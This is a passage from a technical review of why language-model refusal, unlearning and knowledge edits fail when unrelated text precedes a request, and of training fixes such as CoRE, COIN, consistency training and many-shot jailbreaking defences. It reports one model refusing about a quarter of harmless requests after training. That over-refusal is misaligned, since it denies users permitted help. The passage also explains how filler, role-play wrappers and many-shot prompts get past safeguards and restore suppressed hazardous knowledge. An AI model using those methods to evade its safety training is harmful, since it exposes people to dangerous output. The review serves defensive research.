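to the gradient, averaged over the ways the answer could have begun. The covariance is zero if the choice of token makes no difference to the expected harm. After "I apologize, but I cannot", nearly every likely continuation is safe, so the later words give training almost nothing to work with. Young concludes that standard objectives can't make refusal deep, however well a developer optimises them.

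However, all positions share the same weights, so an update from the first token can change the model's output at a position that contributes nothing to the gradient. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers this effect, but only where the probabilities are close to 1.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also trace the pattern to gradients, but they argue that early tokens get a stronger signal because they influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens decays. In their comparison, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. Many of the tokens that the untrained model still preferred were punctuation and formatting, so some of this remaining preference has little to do with safety.

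The training data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that early tokens often distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one, so training examples can carry most of their information in those tokens.

However, a model can make its decision after the first word. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding. Training changed its predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and hardly at all afterwards. This fits Young's analysis, since the outcome stays open until the decision. It also suggests that developers can choose where in the output a safety change acts.

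### How one token can flip an answer

If refusal depends mostly on the opening, filler can undo it by changing very little. Suppose a model chooses between two first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the refusal's logit is higher by 2. The model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If filler lowers the difference by 3, to −1, the probability falls to 27%. This could happen even if the model's other abilities and its predictions for every later token stayed the same.

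A model with deeper safety training would have more chances to stop a harmful answer. If it had a 20% chance of stopping at each of ten later points in an answer, it would finish about 11% of the harmful answers it started. In the example with filler, the rate of harmful answers would then fall from 73% to about 8%.

This is a plausible reason why refusal sometimes collapses while general ability holds up. The padded AgentHarm tests fit this explanation only partly, because some agents in those tests refused later. The obvious test would be to track the logits of the first token as the filler grows, but none of the filler studies discussed so far did this.

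The explanation can't cover every intervention. An unlearned model answering a multiple-choice question writes a single letter, so there are no later tokens for the training to have missed. Hindi filler still restored the ELM models' answers, which means it changed something before the output began. The probe results also indicate this.

### What padding can reveal about location

When adding filler to the prompt restores an answer that the filler doesn't contain, the model must have kept the knowledge, and the intervention must have suppressed it. This inference requires that the score rise well above guessing and that the filler do more than restore the answer format. The ELM results meet both conditions.

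Knowledge may still be in a model even if irrelevant context fails to bring it back. RMU models resisted every filler in Jang and colleagues' tests, which could mean either that RMU had removed the knowledge or that it had suppressed it by a mechanism those particular fillers don't disturb. The editing experiments show that recovery depends heavily on the method used. Baser and colleagues' learned prefix brought back far more of the old answers than a prefix of ordinary text tokens did.

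Recovering an answer also doesn't show where the intervention suppressed it. Filler before a question can change the hidden states of every token in the question at every layer after the first, so the suppression could have happened in almost any of them. To locate it, researchers would have to copy hidden states from a padded run into a clean one, layer by layer, and see which copy restores the answer. Xie and colleagues did this for edited facts, and the same procedure should work for ELM and Hindi text.

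## Training edits to survive preceding text

An edit may fail after preceding text because the editor used prompts without such text. Adding text during the edit can help, but the choice of text matters a lot. MEMIT uses short random prefixes, which help little. CoRE, a later method by Park and colleagues, uses sentences likely to bring back the old answer. COIN, which Zhou and colleagues designed for whole passages, trains a model to make the same predictions from a few recent tokens as from the full text.

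### Random prefixes

MEMIT uses its prefixes twice. It first averages the key over $N$ of them:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Here $x_j$ is a prefix, $s$ is the subject, and $k(x_j + s)$ is the key at the subject's last token. MEMIT then uses gradient descent to find the value $v$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_v(o^* \mid x_j + p) + D(v).$$

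$P_v(o^* \mid x_j + p)$ is the probability that the model gives the new answer $o^*$ after the prefix $x_j$ and the prompt $p$, when $v$ replaces the subject's hidden state. The sum is small when the new answer is likely after every prefix. $D(v)$ penalises changes to how the model completes a neutral phrase such as "Tim Cook is a".

A rare failure of ROME, which also averages its keys, shows how closely an edit can depend on these prefixes. In GPT-2 XL, the first token of a prompt has hidden states quite unlike those of later tokens. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited facts whose subject was usually that first token, using only keys computed with a prefix. The edits worked on 5.2% of plain prompts, but on all of them when the researchers added a random prefix from the set used in editing. Filler helped here, as the input-region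 view would predict, because the edits were fitted to prompts with filler and not to plain ones.

MEMIT's prefixes cover too few kinds of text. Each begins with one of a few common words, such as "The", "Therefore" or "Because". Park and colleagues found that these prefixes barely change the value vectors, so the optimisation never includes the disturbance that a sentence about the iPhone would cause. Sentences containing the subject, the old answer or the new answer changed the vectors much more. Using more sentences, up to 18, added little.

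Random prefixes helped little with neighbouring facts either. When *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) added them to related facts included in an edit, the overall score rose from 60% to 61% for MEMIT and from 53% to 54% for PMET.

### Distracting sentences and a penalty

CoRE keeps MEMIT's procedure but replaces the prefixes with 15 sentences for each edit. Five are built around the subject, five around the old answer and five around the new one. For the Michael Jordan edit, some would mention basketball and others soccer.

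Better prefixes are not enough by themselves, because an edit can overfit to each of them separately. Park and colleagues compared the subject's hidden states after different sentences and found that MEMIT pushed them further apart than they had been before the edit, especially in later layers. The edit had made the model more sensitive to context. CoRE therefore minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}$, where

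$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2.$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ when prefix $i$ comes first. The inner sum runs over every pair of prefixes, or 105 pairs for 15 prefixes. Dividing by the number of layers $L$ and the hidden state length $D$ keeps the penalty on a similar scale across models, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

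Because the distances are squared, the prefix that disturbs the model most accounts for most of the penalty. Suppose three prefixes give one-dimensional hidden states of 1, 2 and 6. The squared pairwise distances are 1, 16 and 25, and the two involving the third prefix make up 41 of the total 42. The optimiser can change only $v$, so it has to find a value that leads later layers to similar states whichever prefix came first.

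For Llama 3, Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.04 and applied the penalty to the 28 layers after the edited one. Larger values of $\lambda$ tended to lower success on clean prompts but damaged the model's general ability less. The table shows edit success after 1,000 edits on CHED, their benchmark of distracting sentences.

| Model and preceding sentence | MEMIT | CoRE's prefixes only | Prefixes and penalty |
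|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3, word related to the new answer | 88.0% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3, word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3, names the old answer | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| Mistral, none | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% |
| Mistral, word related to the old answer | 71.0% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| Mistral, names the old answer | 50.5% | 58.8% | 63.0% |

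CoRE improved most on MEMIT in the contexts where MEMIT was weakest. On Llama 3, it raised the retained effect from 0.80 to 0.90 after a word related to the old answer, and from 0.51 to 0.60 after the old answer itself. General ability hardly changed.

Neither component consistently helped more than the other. After related words, the new prefixes accounted for 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained on Llama 3 but only 3.2 of the 8.8 gained on Mistral. When the sentence named the old answer, the penalty contributed more on Llama 3 and the prefixes contributed more on Mistral.

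Some of this improvement comes from training on sentences much like those in the test, since both CoRE's prefixes and the sentences in the hardest test name the old answer. The tests with related or random sentences are fairer, and the random sentences are the most like true filler. With random sentences in the user's turn, success rose from 87.4% with MEMIT to 92.2% with CoRE. With related sentences, it rose from 73.9% to 84.9%. These tests all used single sentences, so they don't show whether CoRE's edits would still work after a long document.

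CoRE's advantage also depends on the model and the test. On the older GPT-J, its success after related words was 76.7%, almost the same as PMET's 76.6%. On zsRE, a set of questions without distracting text, CoRE scored 1.3 points higher than MEMIT on Llama 3 but 1.9 points lower on GPT-J.

Park and colleagues attribute CoRE's robustness partly to attention, because words related to the old answer received less of it in the edited Llama 3. But those words received the most attention in 58% of sentences after CoRE and 59% after MEMIT, or 66% and 70% when the sentence was in the user's turn. These differences seem too small to explain a gain of about 10 points. CoRE may work mainly by limiting the words' effect on later hidden states, which its penalty measures.

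### Predicting from the last few tokens

CoRE needs each fact written as a subject, a relation and an object, but new information usually arrives in paragraphs. Ordinary fine-tuning can learn directly from a paragraph, but it risks tying each fact to the sentences before it, as Zhou and colleagues' theorem describes.

Neither splitting the passage into sentences nor paraphrasing it fixed the decline in recall for later facts, because splitting removes context that a sentence needs and paraphrasing keeps the context that the model depends on. Training for 10, 20 or 30 steps made no difference to the decline. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, recall declined more in the larger ones.

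COIN keeps the whole passage and adds a second, shorter view of it. At each position $t$ in a passage of $T$ tokens, the model predicts the next token once from everything so far and once from only the last $k$ tokens. The alignment loss is the average KL divergence between the two predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big).$$

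When fewer than $k$ tokens are available near the start of the passage, the short view uses all of them. Zhou and colleagues set $k$ to 5 for chat models and 10 for base models.

Suppose a passage about Lionel Messi contains "Messi won the 2022 World Cup" and each word is one token. With $k = 5$, the short view before "Cup" is "Messi won the 2022 World". If the model gives "Cup" a probability of 95% with the full passage and 40% with the short view, the divergence is about 0.70, counting all other tokens as one alternative. If training raises the short-view probability to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

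The model could also make the two predictions agree by becoming equally unsure in both cases, so COIN needs the usual training loss as well. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \beta\,\|(W - W_0)K_0K_0^{T}\|^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is lower when the model predicts the passage more accurately. The last term penalizes weight changes that would affect keys common in Wikipedia text, much like the term in MEMIT's objective that protects other facts. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two added terms.

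Zhou and colleagues measured context reliance by how much recall declined from the first fact in a passage to the last ones. The ROUGE score, which measures shared wording, fell by 41.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 22.9% with COIN, a 45.2% smaller decline. The researchers suspect the remaining decline is due to the fixed window, since some facts need more than five tokens of context and others need fewer.

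The paper gives its best improvement in editing as 23.6% in one place and 25.6% in others. The 23.6% is the gain in F1 score for shared wording, which rose from 36.0 to 44.5, and the 25.6% is the gain in precision alone, which rose from 31.5 to 39.6. Both gains are relative to ordinary fine-tuning and were measured with the chat version of Llama 3 on UnKEBench, a set of invented passages with questions about their details. Across all 12 comparisons of models and question sets, COIN's F1 was 3.5% to 23.6% higher than the best competing method's.

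Alignment was not responsible for all of that improvement. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3 when Zhou and colleagues removed parts of COIN:

| Training loss | UnKEBench | AKEW, sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| With alignment only | 39.2 | 58.6 |
| With protection of other knowledge only | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| With both | 44.5 | 60.2 |

Alignment produced most of the gain on AKEW, another set of passages. On UnKEBench, the source of the main results, protecting other knowledge helped more than alignment did, even though this protection isn't directly related to context. A fine-tuned model often gives the right answer and then keeps reciting the passage, and the protective term may reduce this recitation.

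The short window may have the side effect of training the model to predict the same continuation whoever the sentence is about. If the passage goes on to say "he won the 2022 World Cup", for example, the last five tokens before "Cup" no longer name Messi. The protective term should limit this, but the proper test would be to ask the model about other people in similar sentences.

COIN also slows training because the short views need extra passes through the model. Zhou and colleagues tested it by removing text, not by adding filler. A model that can predict from five tokens depends less on what came before them, so it might also be less affected by unrelated text, but it has not necessarily learned to ignore it.

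### Edits that overpower the rest of the model

A method can score well on distraction tests for the wrong reason. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) introduced EMMET, which resembles MEMIT but requires each edited key to retrieve its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a close match. On Llama 3, EMMET's edits succeeded 78.0% of the time after a sentence that named the old answer, compared with 55.4% for CoRE's.

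But the same edits ruined the model's general ability. Its score fell from 66.9% to 15.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 74.5% to 0.9% on a test of common sense. The MMLU score is far enough below guessing that it suggests the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. The model also failed far more often on facts that the edits should have left alone. The CHED scoring rule doesn't detect this damage because it checks only for the new and old answers.

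*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that could account for both the resistance and the damage. A model's final hidden state is the sum of contributions from all its layers. Repeated editing makes the edited weight matrices larger, so their contributions take up more of that sum. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the edited layers of Llama 3 supplied about 85% of the total size of all contributions. The paper calls this "importance hacking". If the edited layers outweigh everything else, they also outweigh the information attention brings in from a distracting sentence and from the question itself.

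EMMET's edits are also unusually strong. Llama 3 gave the new answers an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.77 for MEMIT's edits and 0.49 for facts it had learned in ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues reduced EMMET's average to 0.61 by stopping the search for each value as soon as the new answer became the most likely one after every prefix. This improved results over 10,000 edits, probably because later edits disturbed earlier ones less, but it also leaves a smaller margin for related text to overcome. Running CHED on these weaker edits would show how much less they resist such text.

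On GPT-J, however, EMMET had the highest success of any method Park and colleagues tried when related words came first, at 79.2%, and accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 32.7% to 29.7%. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* also found that EMMET and MEMIT performed similarly. The collapse on Llama 3 may therefore depend on the model and the settings as much as on the exact constraint.

### Ignoring distraction without ignoring evidence

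Some preceding text should change the answer. If a document in the prompt reports that Tim Cook has just moved to Google, a model edited to answer "Amazon" should probably take that into account. But CoRE rewards the new answer even after sentences that mention the old one, and COIN penalises predictions that depend on anything more than a few tokens back. Either method could teach a model to discount relevant evidence as well as irrelevant context.

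Even ordinary editing can affect how a model treats evidence, and on facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B one after another or in batches, then tested 174 other facts that the original model knew well. Each test put a passage $c$ in front of a question $q$ and computed

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c),$$

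where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing one. A positive $M$ means that the model favours the competing answer. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, while others presented the competing answer as a genuine update, a plain false claim or a claim with unsupported authority.

A model that weighs evidence well should accept some passages and reject others, so $M$ should vary widely. Cautious fine-tuning of a low-rank adapter reduced the spread of $M$ on plain false claims by 36%, and MEMIT reduced it by 38%. The fine-tuned model became more resistant to the claims and the MEMIT model more accepting of them, but both became worse at distinguishing which facts called for which response.

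To measure the harm, Anand imagined a system that answers only when it is confident, meaning when $M$ is far from zero. The error rate, averaged over all confidence thresholds, rose by 10.7 percentage points with fine-tuning and 10.2 with MEMIT. Random weight changes, matched in size to the fine-tuning, raised it by only 0.5 points.

| Qwen2.5 7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity on ordinary text | Rise in average error |
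|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.8% | 9.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8% | 29.0 | 10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 10.2 points |
| Severe random changes | 37.3% | 26.0 | 8.8 points |

The MEMIT result is arguably stronger evidence than the fine-tuned model, which Anand treats as the clearest case because its MMLU score didn't change. The MEMIT-edited model stayed fairly close to the original in both MMLU score and perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The fine-tuned model's perplexity tripled, and random changes that raised perplexity almost as much did nearly as much harm.

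The harm also appeared when the models answered freely from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with fine-tuning and 45.4% with MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard, with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for every question. The size of the effect is less certain in other models. On Mistral 7B, the rise in average error ranged from 4.7 to 14.9 points when Anand changed only the order of the edits.

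Standard editing tests would not have detected any of this. They did not even detect complete collapse. In three of the five pairings of model and method that Anand tried, MMLU accuracy fell to about chance, while edit success stayed at 100%.

Anand didn't test CoRE or COIN, so it is unclear whether training for robustness makes the problem worse. CoRE's penalty might help by limiting unnecessary changes to the model, or it might make the model ignore context it should use. Making the same 1,000 edits with MEMIT and with CoRE, then running Anand's test on both edited models, would show which. To cover the edited facts themselves, the test would also need passages that report a real change since the edit, so that keeping the edited answer would count as an error.

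Another approach teaches a model to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes Reason-KE, which puts new facts in the prompt and trains the model to reason about which ones apply to the question. With up to four irrelevant facts for every relevant one, Reason-KE was more accurate than the methods it was compared with and lost the least accuracy as irrelevant facts were added. Because the new facts have to be in the prompt each time, this approach does not make an edit stored in the weights more robust.

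## Training refusal and reasoning to survive preceding text

An editor knows what the model should say after "Tim Cook, who works for", so CoRE and COIN can train towards that answer in any context. Refusal and reasoning cover an open-ended range of prompts, and nobody can write the right answer to every one. Trainers therefore look for something that should stay the same when they add text to a prompt. They have tried the model's answer, its hidden states and, less directly, its attention to the relevant parts of the prompt.

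### Padding the training examples

The simplest method is to take an existing training example, such as a harmful request paired with a refusal, and put unrelated text before the request while leaving the refusal unchanged. A model trained on refusals that follow recipes, computer code and plays is less likely to learn to refuse only at the start of a conversation.

*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early safety dataset of about 17,000 examples with long prompts, averaging 40,900 tokens. Some examples put a harmful or misleading question after harmless documents, some hid harmful material inside a long text, and some were harmful throughout. After training on it, six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were safer on a test with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and kept their general abilities.

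Huang and colleagues also removed the long contexts from their dataset, kept the same questions and answers, and mixed these short examples with ordinary training on long documents. This helped less than the full dataset. If long context only impaired the model's general abilities, the mixture should have been enough. The result fits the input-region view better, since the model seems to need safety decisions and long text in the same example.

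The test favored the method, however, because five of its ten tasks also appeared in the training data and the model only had to pick the safe option from four. It also provides little evidence about filler, because the researchers mostly chose documents relevant to the question. By 2026, most of the chat models that Fu and colleagues tested responded safely to a harmful request placed inside 64,000 tokens of other text, but those results don't show whether training on long safety data was the reason.

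Rodionov and colleagues ran a cleaner test with text that really was irrelevant, though on reasoning instead of refusal. They started from a version of Olmo 3 7B that had already learned to reason, and trained it further on 10% of its original reasoning data. Each example had an equal chance of staying unchanged or of gaining a passage of Shakespeare, one unrelated exchange or several unrelated exchanges. The added text never exceeded 16,000 tokens. They then tested the model on 500 mathematics problems, with up to twice that much filler:

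| Text before the problem | Accuracy before training | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy after training | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 2,671 | 96.1% | 2,869 |
| 16,000 tokens of exchanges | 92.2% | 1,781 | 94.5% | 2,674 |
| 32,000 tokens of exchanges | 89.1% | 1,611 | 89.8% | 2,606 |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4% | 1,908 | 93.8% | 2,806 |

Before the extra training, filler shortened the reasoning by 29% to 40%. Afterwards, filler shortened it by 2% to 9%, even at a length the model had never trained on. This is good evidence that the shortening came from a gap in the training data, since a model unable to handle long prompts would not have improved so easily.

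The extra training did not clearly improve accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of exchanges, the model lost 5.4 points before the extra training and 6.3 points after it. The losses in the other two rows shrank by less than a point. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, so all of these changes could be noise. The model learned to write as much as it would without filler, but its extra checking was apparently less useful.

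A model trained on the same 10% of the data without filler would have been a helpful control. Accuracy on clean problems rose by 1.6 points, so some of the gain in the padded rows may come from extra training of any kind. The recovery in reasoning length is harder to explain that way, because later versions of Olmo 3 had much more training and still reasoned less after filler.

Asking the model for more effort didn't work as a substitute for training. When Rodionov and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to reason as thoroughly as possible, it wrote about 14% more on olympiad problems, both with and without filler. Filler still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same as without the instruction.

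### Training towards the model's own clean answer

Padding an old dataset also preserves any flaws in its answers. The answers may come from a weaker model or follow rules the developer has since changed. Consistency training avoids this by having the model generate the answers itself.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of the idea at Google DeepMind. Both start from a clean prompt, $x$, and a wrapped prompt, $x'$, which contains the same request plus text that ought to make no difference. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model answers the clean prompt, and training makes that answer, $y$, more likely after the wrapped one:

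$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the weights being trained. If the model refuses a request without the extra text, it learns to give the same refusal with it.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches hidden states and ignores the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \text{average over } t, \ell \text{ of } \big\|h^{\ell}_{t}(x';\theta) - h^{\ell}_{t}(x;\theta_0)\big\|^2.$$

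The average covers every layer $\ell$ and every token $t$ in the two prompts' shared ending. When the researchers tried to match all the tokens, it badly disrupted the model's behaviour.

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching hidden states could work. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and copied in the hidden states from the clean version of each question. The model then avoided agreeing with the user 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the states at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

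The two methods reduced this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, about equally well. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. The methods differed more on harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from WildJailbreak that each model answered.

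| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| | ACT | 13.5% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| | ACT | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| | BCT | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| | ACT | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 2.9% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini, but the model also began to decline about a quarter of these harmless requests. The training data must be part of the reason. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, so the model trained only on refusals. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. With some other settings, the model refused fewer harmless requests but was slightly less safe.

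The wrappers added role-play instructions, put adversarial text before or after the request, or placed the request in a long list of harmless ones. None of these is plain filler. The list comes closest, but it has no separate score, and the test mixed wrappers the model had trained on with new ones. BCT is therefore a promising way to train against filler, but nobody has tested it on plain filler yet.

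### What matching hidden states would mean for filler

ACT and BCT had different effects on Gemma 3 4B, even though similar hidden states might be expected to lead to similar answers. BCT made the model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike but pushed the hidden states for those prompts further apart, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. Evidently a model can produce the same refusal through quite different internal processing. Using both methods on Gemini gave an average attack success rate of 6.6% over two tests, no better than the 5.7% from BCT alone.

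ACT may still suit filler better than it suited these attacks. When filler comes first, the two prompts share an ending that includes the whole request, so ACT can apply to every token of the request. If the loss reached zero, the last token's final hidden state would be the same with or without filler, and so would the probabilities of the answer's first token, on which refusal depends heavily.

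The answer's tokens can still attend to the filler, because ACT does not constrain the filler's hidden states. Also, if the filler comes after the request, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the user's turn. ACT did reduce attacks that added text at the end, but Irpan and colleagues note that restricting it to the shared ending makes it weaker against them.

Both methods also assume that the clean answer is a good one. A model that gives a harmful answer to the clean prompt would learn to give it more reliably. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work in which consistency training worsened a model's existing misalignment. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by filtering out prompts whose clean answers were harmful, so someone has to decide what counts as good behaviour before the self-supervised training begins.

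### Training against dilution

A model that answers correctly after 16,000 tokens of filler may still attend too little to the request after 100,000. In *FocuSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve attention itself during training. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on long examples works badly because the model hardly attends to the content while it learns. In one 4,096-token example, 30.1% of the attention from the answer went to the first five tokens, and only 13.5% went to the system prompt, user messages and tool results combined.

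FocuSFT trains on each example in two stages. It first attaches a small temporary adapter to some of the later layers and takes two large gradient steps on that example's answer, which briefly makes the model very good at using that example's context. It then updates the permanent weights with the adapter in place and discards the adapter. During training, tokens in the context can also attend to later tokens in the context, which isn't possible in ordinary models. The first token is therefore no longer the only one that every other token can attend to.

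Pei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 examples of up to 4,096 tokens, then tested it on BABILong, which scatters facts through long stories and asks questions about them:

| Length of the story | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two stages only | 82.4% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Full FocuSFT | 84.4% | 72.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

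FocuSFT's gains are large and persist at eight times the training length. Most of them come from the two-stage procedure, since the change to the attention rule lowered scores when Pei and colleagues used it alone. The FocuSFT model started with higher accuracy than the ordinary model, but FocuSFT did little to slow the decline as the context grew. At 32,000 tokens, the FocuSFT model kept 51% of the accuracy it had at 4,000 tokens, while the ordinary model kept 47%.

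With FocuSFT, the share of attention going to content rose from 13.5% to 41.4%, but that was during training, when context tokens could attend to later tokens. They can't do so in ordinary use, and Pei and colleagues don't give the corresponding share there. "Content" also includes everything in the context, whether or not it helps. If a prompt consists of one harmful sentence and a novel, most of the added attention could go to the novel.

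FocuSFT measures reasoning and retrieval, and none of its tests involve harmful requests. A first safety test would be to fine-tune one of the LongGuard study's guardrails with FocuSFT and rerun the padded inputs. If dilution causes most of the missed detections, the margin between "unsafe" and "safe" should shrink more slowly as Wikipedia text accumulates.

### A different failure in unlearned models

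Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) addresses errors that unlearned models make on ordinary questions containing a term from the forgotten subject. This is the reverse of the problem in which filler weakens unlearning. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the texts that the model had learned to forget. Although the correct answer was still there, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% in models unlearned with RMU and similar methods, and by 43.3% in models that had learned to treat the forgotten texts as bad answers.

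RNA changes only the part of the training that preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text. At one layer, it adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the original model's hidden state $z_0$, so with RMU the model trains towards $z_0 + \delta$ instead of $z_0$. This should make the model robust to the kind of small disturbance that a stray forgotten term causes.

RNA recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the first group of methods and 51.7% for the second, with little change in what the models had forgotten. For RMU itself, it recovered only 34.2%. Adding more noise helped up to a point, but adding too much did harm.

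Dang and colleagues also derive an approximate probability that RNA completely cancels the harm from a forgotten term:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+g}\right).$$

$\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance the term causes, $\nu$ is the variance of RNA's noise, and $g$ measures how much more sensitive the model is when the term is present. With $\eta = \nu$ and $g = 1$, the probability is 35%. Quadrupling $\nu$ raises it to 42%, and no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. The measured recoveries are more persuasive than this guarantee.

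None of this shows whether RNA would stop a page of Hindi from restoring an ELM model's biology knowledge. Dang and colleagues state clearly that RNA hides knowledge rather than erasing it. A direct defence against filler would put irrelevant text before the hazardous passages in the part of training that teaches forgetting, so that the model also learned to suppress them in mixed contexts.

### Whether training changes the starting point or the rate

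Any of these methods could look successful at the lengths a developer happens to test and fail at longer ones. The clearest evidence on this comes from prompts that aren't filler at all. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with up to hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant gives harmful answers. As the number of exchanges $n$ grew, the harmful answer to a new request became more likely in a regular way:

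$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ sets the starting point, $\alpha$ sets how fast examples weaken the refusal, and $K$ is a floor that the left side approaches. It matters which of these the training changes. As an invented example, suppose that $K$ is zero and the model starts to give harmful answers once the left side falls to 1.

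| Effect of training | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Doubles the starting point | 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Halves the rate | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| Reduces the rate to zero | 10 | 0 | No number is enough |

Doubling $C$ makes the model look much safer in any test with 100 examples, but someone can still get the original result by using a longer prompt. The model is protected at every prompt length only if the rate is near zero or the floor is above the danger level.

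Anil and colleagues found that standard supervised training and reinforcement learning made models less likely to give harmful answers at first, but did not slow the rate at which adding harmful examples to the prompt raised that likelihood. Training models specifically to respond well to such prompts also failed once the prompts were long enough. The likelihood rose faster in larger models, and followed the same power law on harmless tasks that models learn from examples. The researchers therefore worried that preventing a model from learning from harmful examples might also make it worse at learning from useful ones.

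*Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the rate is fixed because a model behaves as if it were working out which task the prompt contains. The model starts with some odds that the task is "give harmful answers", and each example multiplies those odds. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100 and each example doubles them. After seven examples, the harmful task is the more likely one. If training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 10,000, it takes 14 examples. If training leaves the starting odds at 1 to 100 but cuts the multiplier from 2 to 1.1, it takes 49.

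Arora and colleagues fitted a law of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They found that tuning had lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour but had not made the model slower to pick it up from examples. Their law differs from the power law, but both imply that ordinary safety training only increases the number of examples needed to elicit harmful behaviour.

Later work found that more targeted training can change the rate. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some contained long runs of harmful or insulting exchanges followed by a proper reply, and others were normal conversations. With 48 insulting exchanges in the prompt, one judge rated 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On one set of harmful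 questions, the figure rose from 56% to 98%.

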